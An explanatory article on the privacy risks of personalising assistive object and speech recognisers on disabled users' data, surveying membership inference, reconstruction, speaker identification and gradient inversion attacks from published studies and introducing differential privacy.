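# Privacy when assistive recognition models are personalised on users' data, and what differential privacy protects

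## What an assistive recogniser learns from its user

An assistive recogniser is a machine-learning model that identifies objects, speech, sounds, faces or gestures for a disabled person. A blind person may use one to find their keys on a crowded table, and a person with cerebral palsy may use one to turn their speech into text that a stranger can follow. Developers usually train a general model on a very large collection of ordinary photographs or recordings, then personalise it by training it further on examples from the one person who will use it. Personalisation can make a tool work for someone it would otherwise fail. It also leaves traces of the person's examples in the model, and somebody who obtains the model, or can only give it inputs and read its outputs, may be able to learn something about the person from those traces. The main formal defence is differential privacy, a mathematical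 guarantee that limits how much any one example or any one person's data can change the outcome of training. How much it protects depends on whose data went into the model and at which stage.

### Teaching a phone to find one person's things

The stages are easiest to see in a teachable object recogniser, which a blind or low-vision user trains on videos or photos of their own belongings. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for building such recognisers, for which 77 blind or low-vision people used their phones to film 486 objects in 3,822 videos. Each person filmed about seven objects, with about six videos of each object on its own and about two of it among other things. Twelve of the 77 contributed only one object, and the researchers merged these people with one another or with other small contributors, leaving 67 "users" in the benchmark. A per-user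 privacy analysis on ORBIT therefore treats a few groups of people as single users.

Massiceti and colleagues divide the work into three steps: train, personalise, recognise.

The training step happens before the app reaches its user. Developers take videos from many people (44 of the ORBIT users) and repeatedly simulate personalisation. Each time, they pick a few videos of one person's objects, let the model learn from them, test it on other videos by the same person, and adjust it to learn better from a few examples. This mainly produces a backbone, the large part of the model that turns an input into a list of numbers called features. A good backbone produces similar features for two pictures of the same mug.

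To personalise the model, the user films their own things. The number of training examples per class, here per object, goes by the name of shots. The lightest method leaves the backbone alone and builds only a new head, the small final layer that turns features into labels. Morrison, Grayson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI*, did this in Find My Things, an app that Microsoft has since made publicly available inside its free Seeing AI app. The user records four short videos of an object. The app picks 20 frames from each, runs all 80 through the backbone, and stores the average. If *f* is the backbone and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the chosen frames of object *k*, the stored "prototype" is

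*c*ₖ = (1/*n*) · [*f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)], with *n* = 80.

This took about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro. The data amount to four shots if one counts videos or 80 if one counts frames, so a promise to protect "one example" could cover a whole video or only a single frame. The app samples a frame each time the camera has moved two millimetres, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

When the user later looks for the object, the app computes features for parts of each camera frame and compares them with the stored prototype. If the match is close enough, the app uses sounds and vibrations to guide the user towards the object.

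Other methods change more of the model. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller, specific dataset, and full fine-tuning updates every parameter. An adapter is a small set of added or selected parameters that developers train while the rest of the backbone stays fixed. FiLM adapters multiply each feature channel by one learned number and add another. LoRA adapters replace a large weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000 and the "rank" is 8, developers train 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

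Personalisation methods that use more computation are not always much more accurate. In the 2021 experiments by Massiceti and colleagues, fine-tuning identified 53.7% of frames correctly in cluttered scenes, while simple averaging identified 50.3% with about a hundredth of the computation. Accuracy also varied widely between people, and with averaging it fell to about 25% for some users. In 2023, Morrison and colleagues found averaging slightly more accurate with the small backbone used in Find My Things, at 69.8% on ORBIT's test set against 68.8% for fine-tuning. A much larger backbone reached 74.8% but was far too slow on a phone.

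The training step needs disabled people's data too. Massiceti and colleagues trained the same four methods on an existing collection of tidy, well-framed images and then tested them on the blind users' simpler videos. Accuracy was 6 to 28 percentage points lower than with training on ORBIT. A teachable recogniser therefore learns from both the people whose recordings shaped the backbone and the user whose recordings shaped the personal part, and a privacy guarantee for one need not cover the other.

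### Why a general model falls short

Speech gives the strongest evidence for personalisation. The usual measure is word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% when a recogniser inserts many words. General recognisers still do badly on dysarthric speech, which results when illness or injury impairs control of the speech muscles. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (2026) points out that the mismatch between speaker and recogniser persists from one sentence to the next, unlike one caused by a noisy room.

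Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, measured how much speech a person must record before the recogniser becomes useful. They fine-tuned a separate model for each of 195 speakers from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of disordered speech. Their target for home automation commands, such as "turn on the radio", was a word error rate of 15% or less, at which the Google Assistant carried out about 80% of such commands. The general model, trained on 162,000 hours of typical speech, met the target for 35% of speakers. Fine-tuning on 50 phrases from each speaker, or three to four minutes of audio, raised the share to 63%, and 250 phrases, or 18 to 20 minutes, raised it to 79%. Fine-tuning on all of a speaker's recordings, a median of about two hours, raised it to 90%.

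The averages hide how sharply results varied with the number of a speaker's own phrases the model had trained on. This table gives the share of speakers in Tobin and Tomanek's study who met the home-automation target, grouped by that number.

| Speech impairment | Speakers | None | 10 phrases | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
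| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Four minutes of recorded speech is nearly enough for a mildly impaired speaker. Severely impaired speakers usually need more, and every further phrase helps. Even these figures may overstate how well the method works, since every speaker in the study had managed to record more than 1,000 phrases.

In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech*, Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues (2021) simulated training a recogniser on a phone for 100 speakers, with 50 phrases each. The simulated phone collected five phrases, trained on them, and could then discard them before collecting the next five. Median word error rate fell from 33.6% to 9.7%. In a subset of 20 speakers, the median share of home-automation commands understood correctly rose from 40% to 81%.

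About three quarters of each gain came from a "seed" model, before any training on the user's own speech. This model had already been fine-tuned on speech from more than 1,000 other people with disordered speech, and it alone lowered WER to 15.4% and raised command success to 71%. This is perhaps the most useful result here for thinking about privacy, because much of the benefit came from a model that many disabled people share. The gain was more modest in the one live trial, where a deaf speaker with severely impaired speech spent just under an hour recording and training on a Pixel 3 phone, and transcript accuracy rose from 48% to 63%.

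General recognisers have improved a great deal since those 2021 results, but the gap has not closed. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) adapted OpenAI's Whisper to the speech of Condado, who has cerebral palsy. On 100 sentences held out from training, LoRA training on a few hundred of his own utterances cut the WER from 30% to 12% for the large model and from 49% to 17% for the medium one. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026) worked with a German speaker whose dysarthria comes from a brain disease. Unadapted, Whisper had a WER of 128.4%. Full fine-tuning reduced this to 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings and to 9.7% with nearly 100 hours. LoRA did between 15% and 39% worse, in relative terms, for the same amount of data, so a small adapter may not suffice when speech is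 very unusual. Each study concerns a single person, so the results show possible gains but can't establish how common they are.

Most people could not provide a hundred hours anyway. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) reports that participants with cerebral palsy needed about four hours, including breaks, to produce 30 minutes of recordings. Project Euphonia cut its request from 1,500 phrases per person to 300, according to Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024) in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*. Designers can count on a few videos per object or some minutes of speech, and seldom much more.

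### What the examples contain

The videos used to train an assistive recogniser capture the user's home as well as the object, and this is by design. Find My Things asks the user to film the object on a table, a chair and the floor, because varied backgrounds make recognition more reliable. In the second phase of ORBIT's collection, the researchers asked for each object to be filmed where it would normally be.

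The objects a user records can reveal private information. Most of the objects ORBIT collectors chose were things like remote controls, wallets and white canes, but the list in Massiceti and colleagues also includes blister packs of painkillers, an insulin pen, a hearing aid, an ID wallet, a condom box, a cannabis vape battery and several front doors. The typed labels are revealing even without the pictures, since "insulin pen" suggests diabetes.

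ORBIT's researchers checked every video by hand and rejected any that contained personally identifiable information. Someone teaching a phone at home has no such reviewer and may be unable to see what else is in the frame. Some software flags documents or bystanders, but *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) notes that developers built it for sighted users and have not adapted it to work without vision. Automatic blurring helps only partly because, as *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026) points out, blind users cannot readily verify the result.

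*Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) describes more of what blind people photograph. Its 21 interviewees in the United States had used AI tools to read prescription labels, pregnancy tests, bank statements, tax documents and unopened post. One worried about a roommate's private things in view, and another about a child in the background. People mostly sent these pictures off for a description, not to train a recogniser, so the comparison is imperfect, but both kinds of picture are taken in the same rooms with the same cameras. Capturing bystanders and sending images at the time of use also raise separate privacy problems, however the recogniser is trained.

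A person's voice can itself reveal a medical condition. Jiang and colleagues describe a Euphonia collection of 1.2 million utterances from about 2,000 people with conditions including Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Speech-language pathologists graded more than three quarters of the speakers on 40 characteristics, including tremor, breathiness and overall severity. Staff removed identifying details from the spontaneous conversations before adding them to the collection, but this does not remove characteristics such as tremor from the recordings. A recogniser adapted to one dysarthric speaker has to fit the same features from which a listener might guess the diagnosis.

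### What users want, and what the policies offer

Disabled people weigh these risks differently, and many think the technology gives them more privacy. One woman told Sharma and colleagues that she used AI to interpret her medical reports because otherwise she would have to ask her sister, who would pass them on to a brother-in-law. Another participant avoided processing photos of a meal at an expensive restaurant because he feared losing his disability benefits over signs of spending. Several participants wanted their data processed on the device, or a guarantee that the company would keep none of it.

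In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, reported in *Privacy Concerns*, 60% of blind and low-vision users of visual description tools said they would choose AI over a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, 16% would. Disabled respondents were somewhat more willing than others to give up privacy for independence, which may reflect need more than indifference to privacy. In open answers, participants also worried about companies training models on their data without their knowledge, and about leaks that nobody could undo.

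In *Using a participatory activities toolkit to elicit privacy expectations*, Hamidi, Poneres and colleagues (2020) interviewed six older adults with pointing and typing difficulties about software that adapts to a user's changing abilities. The participants disagreed about whether such software should collect their data at all, but held strong views on who should have access to it. *Understanding How to Inform Blind and Low-Vision Users about Data Privacy* (2023) found that blind and low-vision users face heightened risks, often take insufficient steps against them, and do not necessarily look for privacy information.

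Privacy policies may tell users little about how assistive products handle their data. *Decoding the Privacy Policies of Assistive Technologies* (Crawford, Khoo and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of 18 products and found no protections specific to disabled people. The policies served mainly to protect the companies legally. They described storage and security inconsistently, often failed to separate essential from non-essential data, and were frequently unclear about sharing with third parties. In a summary of the study, Crawford adds that some companies reserve the right to keep user data indefinitely for legal defence, and that some policies list sexual orientation or citizenship status among the data collected without making clear why the tool needs it. A company's practices may be better or worse than its policy. The findings also concern only the data itself, and a company could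 delete every recording on request but keep a model it had trained on them.

### Who might see the data or the model

Four kinds of observer come up repeatedly, and they differ in what they can reach.

- The vendor, or a research group in the vendor's place, may hold the recordings, the personal model, or both.
- Other users of a shared model receive its parameters, or at least its answers, if the vendor has used one person's examples to improve the model that everybody gets.
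- Someone with the device or a backup of it, such as a relative, a repairer or a thief, may be able to copy the model file and whatever recordings the app has kept.
- Someone who can only query the model sees its labels or transcripts, sometimes with confidence scores, and nothing of its inner workings.

Which of them matters most depends largely on where the personal model sits.

| Arrangement | Example | Where the user's examples go |
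|---|---|---|
| On the phone | Find My Things, by Morrison and colleagues | The phone averages them; backbone and prototypes form a single file on the device |
| On the user's own hardware | The adapted Whisper of Condado and Lobo | Training and recognition both run locally, and no audio leaves the user's machine |
| On a server | The German speaker's app, by Huber and colleagues | The app sends audio to the server for transcription; the server saves the user's corrections along with the sound |
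| Divided between devices and a server | The system of Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* | Recordings stay with each speaker; trained model parts go to the server |

The last arrangement is a form of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates computed from their data instead of the data itself. Zhong and colleagues tested it in simulation with 16 dysarthric speakers, using some layers shared by all speakers and others specific to each one. For the speakers who were hardest to understand, WER was still about 69%, compared with 59.5% when the researchers pooled all the recordings on one server. Keeping recordings off the server reduced accuracy most for these speakers, whose speech was already recognised least accurately. The updates also carry some information about each speaker,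 since the server receives parameters shaped by that person's voice.

Keeping everything on the device also has drawbacks. Huber and colleagues chose a server because a large model transcribes much faster there, but they acknowledge that local processing would be better for privacy. Condado and Lobo show that a determined user can avoid the cloud, but note that Project Euphonia's open-source toolkit relies on cloud services by default. Local storage keeps recordings from the vendor, but it does little to protect them if the phone is stolen, and it does nothing for earlier contributors, whose recordings helped train the backbone model now on every user's device.

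Personalisation makes a model depend on one person's examples, while privacy requires that it not depend on them too much. Each example could have little influence if there were thousands per person, but an assistive recogniser may have only four videos or 50 phrases to learn from, so it has to rely heavily on each. The people with the most severe impairments need the most personal data to get a usable recogniser, find that data hardest to produce, and may disclose the most by producing it. They also have the least freedom to refuse if the alternative is a voice assistant that does not understand them or a stranger reading their post.

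## How a personalised model reveals its training data

Training a recogniser on four videos of an insulin pen affects its parameters, even though the model does not store the videos. Attacks use this effect to recover information about the training data, ranging from whether a particular picture was used to a recognisable likeness of it. Some attacks need only the model's answers, while others need a copy of its parameters or of the updates that a phone sends to a server.

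### Deciding whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a given example was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the example, or something close to it, so the attack can confirm that the model was trained on it but can't produce a new picture or recording. This matters most when being in the training data is itself revealing. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where anyone whose blood tests were used for training has cancer. Similarly, being in the training data of the shared seed model that Tomanek and colleagues built from disordered speech would suggest that a person has a speech disorder. With a personal model, everybody already knows whose data was used, so the attack can only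 confirm details, such as that the owner trained their phone to recognise a particular object in a particular room.

A model usually gives the correct label a higher probability when the picture comes from its training data. An attacker could flag every picture that gets a high probability, but this would also flag easy pictures that any competent model would label correctly. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for how easy each picture is.

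1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's training data and trains many "shadow models" by the same method. About half of them have the example in question in their training data and the rest do not.
2. The attacker gives the example to every shadow model and notes the probability *p* that each assigns to the correct label. Rescaling it as *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) produces scores that roughly follow a bell curve.
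3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the example, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the scores from models that did not, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. The attacker queries the target model, obtains its score *s*, and divides the height of the first curve at *s* by the height of the second:

LR = N(*s*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ_out²).

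If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the example was in the training data. Suppose shadow models trained on a photo of a mug score it around 6, the others score it around 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5.5 from the target model is then about 400 times as likely under the first curve as under the second.

A lower threshold raises the true positive rate (TPR), the share of training examples that the attack flags. It also raises the false positive rate (FPR), the share of other examples that it wrongly flags. Researchers usually report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, because an attacker who identifies a few training examples with near certainty does more harm than one who guesses slightly better than chance on every example.

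Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, ran LiRA with 256 shadow models against classifiers trained on very little data. They froze a pretrained backbone and trained only a head on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes. When they used 10 images per class, or 1,000 in all, the attack identified 82.2% of the training images at an FPR of 0.1%. Given 1,000 training images and 1,000 others, it would correctly flag about 822 of the training images and wrongly flag about one of the others.

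Even this light form of training leaks a lot, because the head can fit ten images per class perfectly although the backbone never changes. Tobaben and colleagues found that models without privacy protection labelled nearly all their training images correctly but were much less accurate on new images when trained with few shots, a gap that LiRA exploits. Models with trained FiLM adapters were consistently less exposed than head-only models, perhaps because they generalise better. More shots also reduced the exposure, and differential privacy reduced it greatly.

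### Why each of a few examples stands out

A later paper from the same Helsinki group, *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024), explains the effect of shots using a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier represents each class by the average of its training examples, much as Find My Things does with its prototypes. Let *m* be the true centre of a class in feature space, and let the model estimate it by averaging *S* examples. The model scores an example *x* by its inner product with that average, which grows as the two vectors align.

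If *x* is one of the *S* examples, it makes up 1/*S* of the average and so raises its own score, typically by ⟨*x*, *x* − *m*⟩/*S*. The attacker has to spot this rise against the random variation that comes from the choice of the other examples. That variation has a standard deviation of about √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*/*S*), where Σ describes how much examples of the class differ from one another. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

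signal/noise ≈ ⟨*x*, *x* − *m*⟩ / (√*S* · √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*)).

The signal shrinks in proportion to 1/*S*, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*S*, so examples get harder to detect as their number grows. For large *S* this leads to a power law:

log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ log *S* + constant.

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the attacker's advantage over guessing. For a given number of examples, the advantage also depends on the chosen false positive rate and on how unusual *x* is for its class, so an unusual picture stays easier to detect than a typical one.

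For a teachable recogniser, the effective *S* is smaller than the number of frames if an attacker wants to know whether a whole video was used. The 80 frames behind a Find My Things prototype come from only four videos, so each video contributes a quarter of the average, compared with an eightieth for a single frame. The approximation becomes unreliable at such small numbers, but it is fairly clear that a whole video is easier to detect than one frame.

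Real classifiers followed the law closely. Tobaben and colleagues (2024) trained heads on a pretrained vision transformer for several image collections, and found slopes near −0.5 except at the lowest false positive rates. A formula fitted to these results also predicted the exposure of models with a different backbone and of models with FiLM adapters, but underestimated it for models trained from scratch. Exposure tended to increase with the number of classes, though less regularly.

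Additional data protected the most exposed examples much less. On a two-class collection of tissue images, the researchers measured the attack's success for each image separately. High quantiles of exposure, which describe the more vulnerable images without depending on one extreme case, fell with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57. The most exposed image had a slope of only −0.27. At that rate, halving the attacker's advantage takes about 13 times as many examples, rather than four times as many.

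Tobaben and colleagues (2024) then extrapolated how many shots a model trained without differential privacy would need before LiRA did no better than a differential privacy guarantee allows. Epsilon (ε) is the main measure of such a guarantee's strength, and smaller values mean more privacy. The table gives the results for two classes.

| ε | Average example, FPR 10% | Average example, FPR 1% | Average example, FPR 0.1% | Most exposed example, FPR 10% |
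|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 1.00 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

The table does not show that 19,000 examples per class protect privacy as well as training with ε = 1. The guarantee is an upper limit on what any attack could achieve, and LiRA usually does far worse than that limit against a model that has the guarantee. The billions in the last column are also far outside the range of the researchers' data. Still, the table shows that relying on more recordings for privacy is impractical, since nobody will film an object such as a white cane 19,000 times.

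### The dispute over realistic attacks

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argued that results like these exaggerate the danger. They trained their target models as a careful developer would, using standard measures against overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training data much better than new data. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, these measures cut LiRA's TPR from 10.3% to 2.7% at an FPR of 0.1%. When they also started from a pretrained backbone, the TPR fell to 0.5%, while accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

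They also took away two advantages that earlier evaluations had often given the attacker. One was a threshold set with knowledge of the target's own training data, and the other was the assumption that half of all candidates are members. When members are rare, a few false alarms can swamp the correct answers. If π is the share of candidates who are members, the attack's precision, meaning the share of flagged examples that really are members, is

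precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Jebreel and Sánchez used shadow models to set the attack's threshold for the pretrained CIFAR-10 model, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Precision, the share of flagged images that were in the training data, averaged 84% when half the candidates were training images, 37% when 10% were, and 5% when 1% were. The flagged images also changed from one training run to the next. At a much stricter threshold, the attack flagged about 4,800 images in at least one of 12 otherwise identical training runs of an overfitting-resistant model. It flagged only 7.6% of those images in all 12 runs. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was more stable.

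A review from the same group goes further. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, set five conditions for a genuine threat:

- the training data must make it possible to disclose something sensitive
- the target model must not be badly overfitted
- its accuracy must be close to the best available
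- the attack must reach at least 95% precision when a tenth of candidates are members
- the attack must be affordable.

None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all of these conditions. They add that most training sets cover only part of a population, so a target can plausibly deny having been in the data, while everyone already knows who is in a complete census. They conclude that differential privacy reduces accuracy more than the threat justifies.

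Much of this is persuasive for a large model trained well on plenty of data, but less so for a personal recogniser. Jebreel and Sánchez trained their models on hundreds or thousands of examples per class, and they acknowledge that scarce data can bring the leak back. Their own precision formula supports the same conclusion. With the TPR of 82.2% and FPR of 0.1% from the ten-shot experiment, precision is about 99% when a tenth of candidates are members and about 89% when a hundredth are. But this calculation assumes that the attacker can set the threshold accurately, which is hard without access to the target's training data.

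Two of the review's conditions also fit personalisation badly. Jebreel and colleagues exclude models whose accuracy is more than ten percentage points higher on training data than on new data, on the grounds that nobody should deploy them. A developer with a large dataset can close such a gap, but a user with four videos may be unable to. Jebreel and colleagues also class any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding. Training 256 speech recognisers would take a lot of computing, but training a head on a frozen backbone takes little.

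The attacker's need for data is a more serious obstacle. LiRA requires the example itself and a supply of similar ones, and a stranger would rarely have a photograph of the medicine on a user's kitchen table. A relative might have one, and the vendor might have the whole recording, though the vendor would then have little need for the attack. However, an exact copy is not always necessary. When Knolle and colleagues gave the attack only part of a medical record, such as age, sex, complaints and vital signs, it generally worked less well, but some patients remained highly exposed.

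The Helsinki group has criticised common ways of measuring vulnerability to membership inference, including methods it has used itself. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two practices that inflate the results. The first is drawing all the training sets from one fixed pool, as researchers usually do. If each set contains *N* of the pool's *N*₊ examples, the sets overlap, and the part of the variance in scores that comes from the choice of data is multiplied by about 1 − *N*/*N*₊. When each set uses half the pool, that variance is about half what it should be, and the two bell curves look too easy to tell apart. The second is pooling the scores of many examples and applying one threshold to all of them. An average FPR of 0.1% can then include much higher rates for some examples and much lower rates for others.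 The paper gives corrections for both problems, and these lowered the measured exposure of models with a trained head and trained FiLM adapters.

The 82.2% figure may therefore be too high. As a rough guide, suppose that the experiment drew each training set from a pool twice its size, that all the variation in scores came from the choice of data, and that every image was equally exposed. Correcting for the pool would then reduce 82% to about 40%, which is still 400 times the false positive rate.

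A low average success rate for an attack can also hide a high risk to some individuals. In a 2024 experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, cited by Jälkö and colleagues, the average true positive rate was 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it reached 99.9% for individual examples. Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern in seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and emergency department records. They took steps against overfitting and trained 200 models per dataset. For each record, they calculated the probability that a model trained on it would give a higher score than a model that was not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The attack's success was close to chance across all records together, but almost perfect for a few patients.

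Larger models exposed more people. On a collection of about 16,500 skin images, no records scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model. With a vision transformer pretrained on more than 14 million photographs, one in ten did, although this model also made much better diagnoses. Each model had thousands of training images for only three classes, so neither a pretrained backbone nor a fair amount of data is enough to protect everybody. The attack doesn't need many resources either. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model and no specialised hardware. Their attack scored 0.61 and 0.65 on average, though the members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

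The exposed records were often unusual. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. A shared speech recogniser may well behave similarly, leaving a few people with rare or severe impairments easy to detect even though most contributors are well hidden and the average risk is low.

### Rebuilding the pictures

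In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has no candidate picture and tries to recover the training images themselves. The attacker does have a copy of the trained classifier's parameters and of the public backbone it is built on. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, recovered likenesses of training photographs from these alone.

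Their method relies on a mathematical result about certain neural networks. If training continues long enough, the parameters θ settle into a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1,

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ *y*ᵢ ∇θ φ(*x*ᵢ, θ),

where φ is the classifier's output, *x*ᵢ is the feature vector of training image *i*, and ∇θ φ shows how that output would change with each parameter. The weights λᵢ are zero or positive, and only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes have positive ones. The attacker knows θ, so the unknowns are the feature vectors and their weights.

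Oz and colleagues begin with random feature vectors and adjust them until the right side of the equation is as close as possible to the left. Repeating this with different settings produces 25,000 to 50,000 candidates, most of them useless. Good candidates tend to resemble one another, so the researchers group similar ones, keep the largest groups and average each. An attacker can therefore identify good candidates without the original pictures. Finally, the researchers search for an image whose features match each average. This takes about 30 minutes per image on a single graphics processor, so an attacker could process dozens in a day.

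In the main experiments, the classifiers learned from 100 photographs, either of food or of plants and animals. Many of the reconstructions clearly resembled particular training images in subject, colour and layout, but were not exact copies. The method also worked with ten classes of ten images each, close to the size of one person's collection of belongings. Reconstruction was already possible while the classifiers' accuracy on new images was still improving, so it did not require abnormally long training.

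Reconstruction depended on several conditions, however. The classifier on top of the backbone had a hidden layer of 500 units, and the method struggled with the simpler linear heads that are common in practice. It is also known to work much less well without weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps parameters small. Larger training sets make reconstruction harder. Training data was also harder to reconstruct with older convolutional backbones than with transformers, and with CLIP, a popular backbone, the results often preserved the kind of object but not its appearance. Oz and colleagues left fully fine-tuned models for future work.

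A typical teachable recogniser therefore seems fairly safe from the complete attack, since it has a linear head or only a set of averages. But a Find My Things prototype, which is one of these averages, is already a feature vector, so somebody who copied the file from a phone could skip the first stage and search directly for a matching image. The result would presumably be a blend of 80 frames, with the object clearer than the varying backgrounds. Oz and colleagues did not test such prototypes, but they did obtain recognisable pictures from averages of similar candidates. Even a blurred likeness of a pill packet or an HIV test might harm the user.

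### What speech models give away

A speech recogniser adapted to one person's voice can reveal who that person is, even if the model file doesn't name them. *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models in a Federated Learning Framework* (Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who has the general model and copies of models adapted to individual speakers, but none of the speech used to adapt them. The attacker runs the same unrelated recordings through the general model and an adapted one, and subtracts the outputs of a given layer. The average and spread of these differences form a "footprint" of the adaptation. Two models with similar footprints were probably adapted to the same speaker.

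The measure of success is the equal error rate, which is the error at the similarity threshold where the share of true matches rejected equals the share of false matches accepted. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing, and 0% is perfect identification. With about four minutes of speech per model, the best layer gave an equal error rate of 0.86%. Mdhaffar, Bonastre and colleagues (2021) had earlier compared the changes in the weights directly, in *Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, and reached 9.07%.

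Many people with disordered speech would record at least that much to personalise a recogniser. An attacker with recordings of a known person, perhaps from a video or a voicemail, could adapt a model to that person's voice and compare it with a stolen personalised model. Searching a large population would still be unreliable, because at an error rate of 0.86%, a comparison with 10,000 strangers would produce about 86 false matches. Checking whether the stolen model belongs to one suspected person is much easier. These experiments used recordings of public talks and an older type of recogniser than Whisper, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a LoRA adapter for a dysarthric speaker. Such an adapter may be more distinctive, because it has to change the model more to fit the voice.

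Speech models can also memorise what people say. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) covered the names in training recordings with noise and gave the altered recordings to a trained recogniser. It filled the gap with the correct name 11.8% of the time, and with some name from the training data 55.2% of the time. This attack requires the rest of the sentence but no access to the model's parameters. When the researchers used synthetic voices and sentences from outside the training data, the recogniser still produced the correct name 2.5% of the time, though a common name will sometimes be correct by chance.

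Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, tested memorisation in a way that leaves less room for lucky guesses. They sped up recordings of random words so much that a recogniser could not ordinarily transcribe them, then added them to the training data. Large recognisers still transcribed the recordings they had been trained on, which they could do only by memorising them.

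Both experiments concerned general models with large training sets. A personal recogniser trains repeatedly on a few hundred phrases at most, and the most useful phrases to record are often private, such as the names of carers, an address or a request for a particular medicine. Somebody who picked up the user's phone and mumbled half a sentence might see the recogniser complete it. How often that would happen is uncertain, but repeated training on so few phrases makes memorisation more likely.

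Federated learning gives attackers another way to recover training data, because the server receives updates during training. In gradient inversion, the attacker has an update and the model it applies to. A gradient is the list of small parameter changes computed from a training example. The attacker starts with random noise as a false example, computes its gradient, compares that with the real one, and adjusts the noise until the two match. If the match is close enough, the result resembles the original recording.

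In *Differential Privacy Enables Fair and Accurate AI-Based Analysis of Speech Disorders While Protecting Patient Data*, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) used 200 hours of recordings from 2,839 German speakers to train models that detect speech disorders. Without privacy protection, gradient inversion reconstructed training samples that could identify the speaker.

The attack is easiest when an update comes from one recording or very few. It gets harder when a phone trains on many phrases before sending an update, as phones in most federated systems do, because the update then mixes the effects of many examples. A recogniser that learns from five phrases at a time and sends each result to a server would be relatively easy to attack. Tobaben and colleagues note that cryptography can partly solve this problem by letting the server see only the sum of many users' updates. The cryptography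 does not protect against somebody who attacks the finished model.

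## What differential privacy guarantees, and for whom

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a model, and it limits what anybody can infer from the finished model, whichever attack they use. Suppose, for example, that a speech project wants to publish how many of its contributors have Parkinson's disease, and the true number is 412. Someone who already knows every contributor's diagnosis but one could work out the last person's from the exact count. The project therefore adds a random number to the count before publishing it. This number is usually small and is as likely to be negative as positive. A published figure of 411.3 could easily have come from a true count of either 411 or 412, so it reveals little about the remaining person. The count is still useful because an error of one or two hardly matters in 412.

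### The definition

Let *M* be a randomised procedure, such as a training method that adds noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two "adjacent" datasets, meaning that they are identical except that one of them contains an extra unit of data, such as one photograph or everything from one person. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *T* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *T*] + δ.

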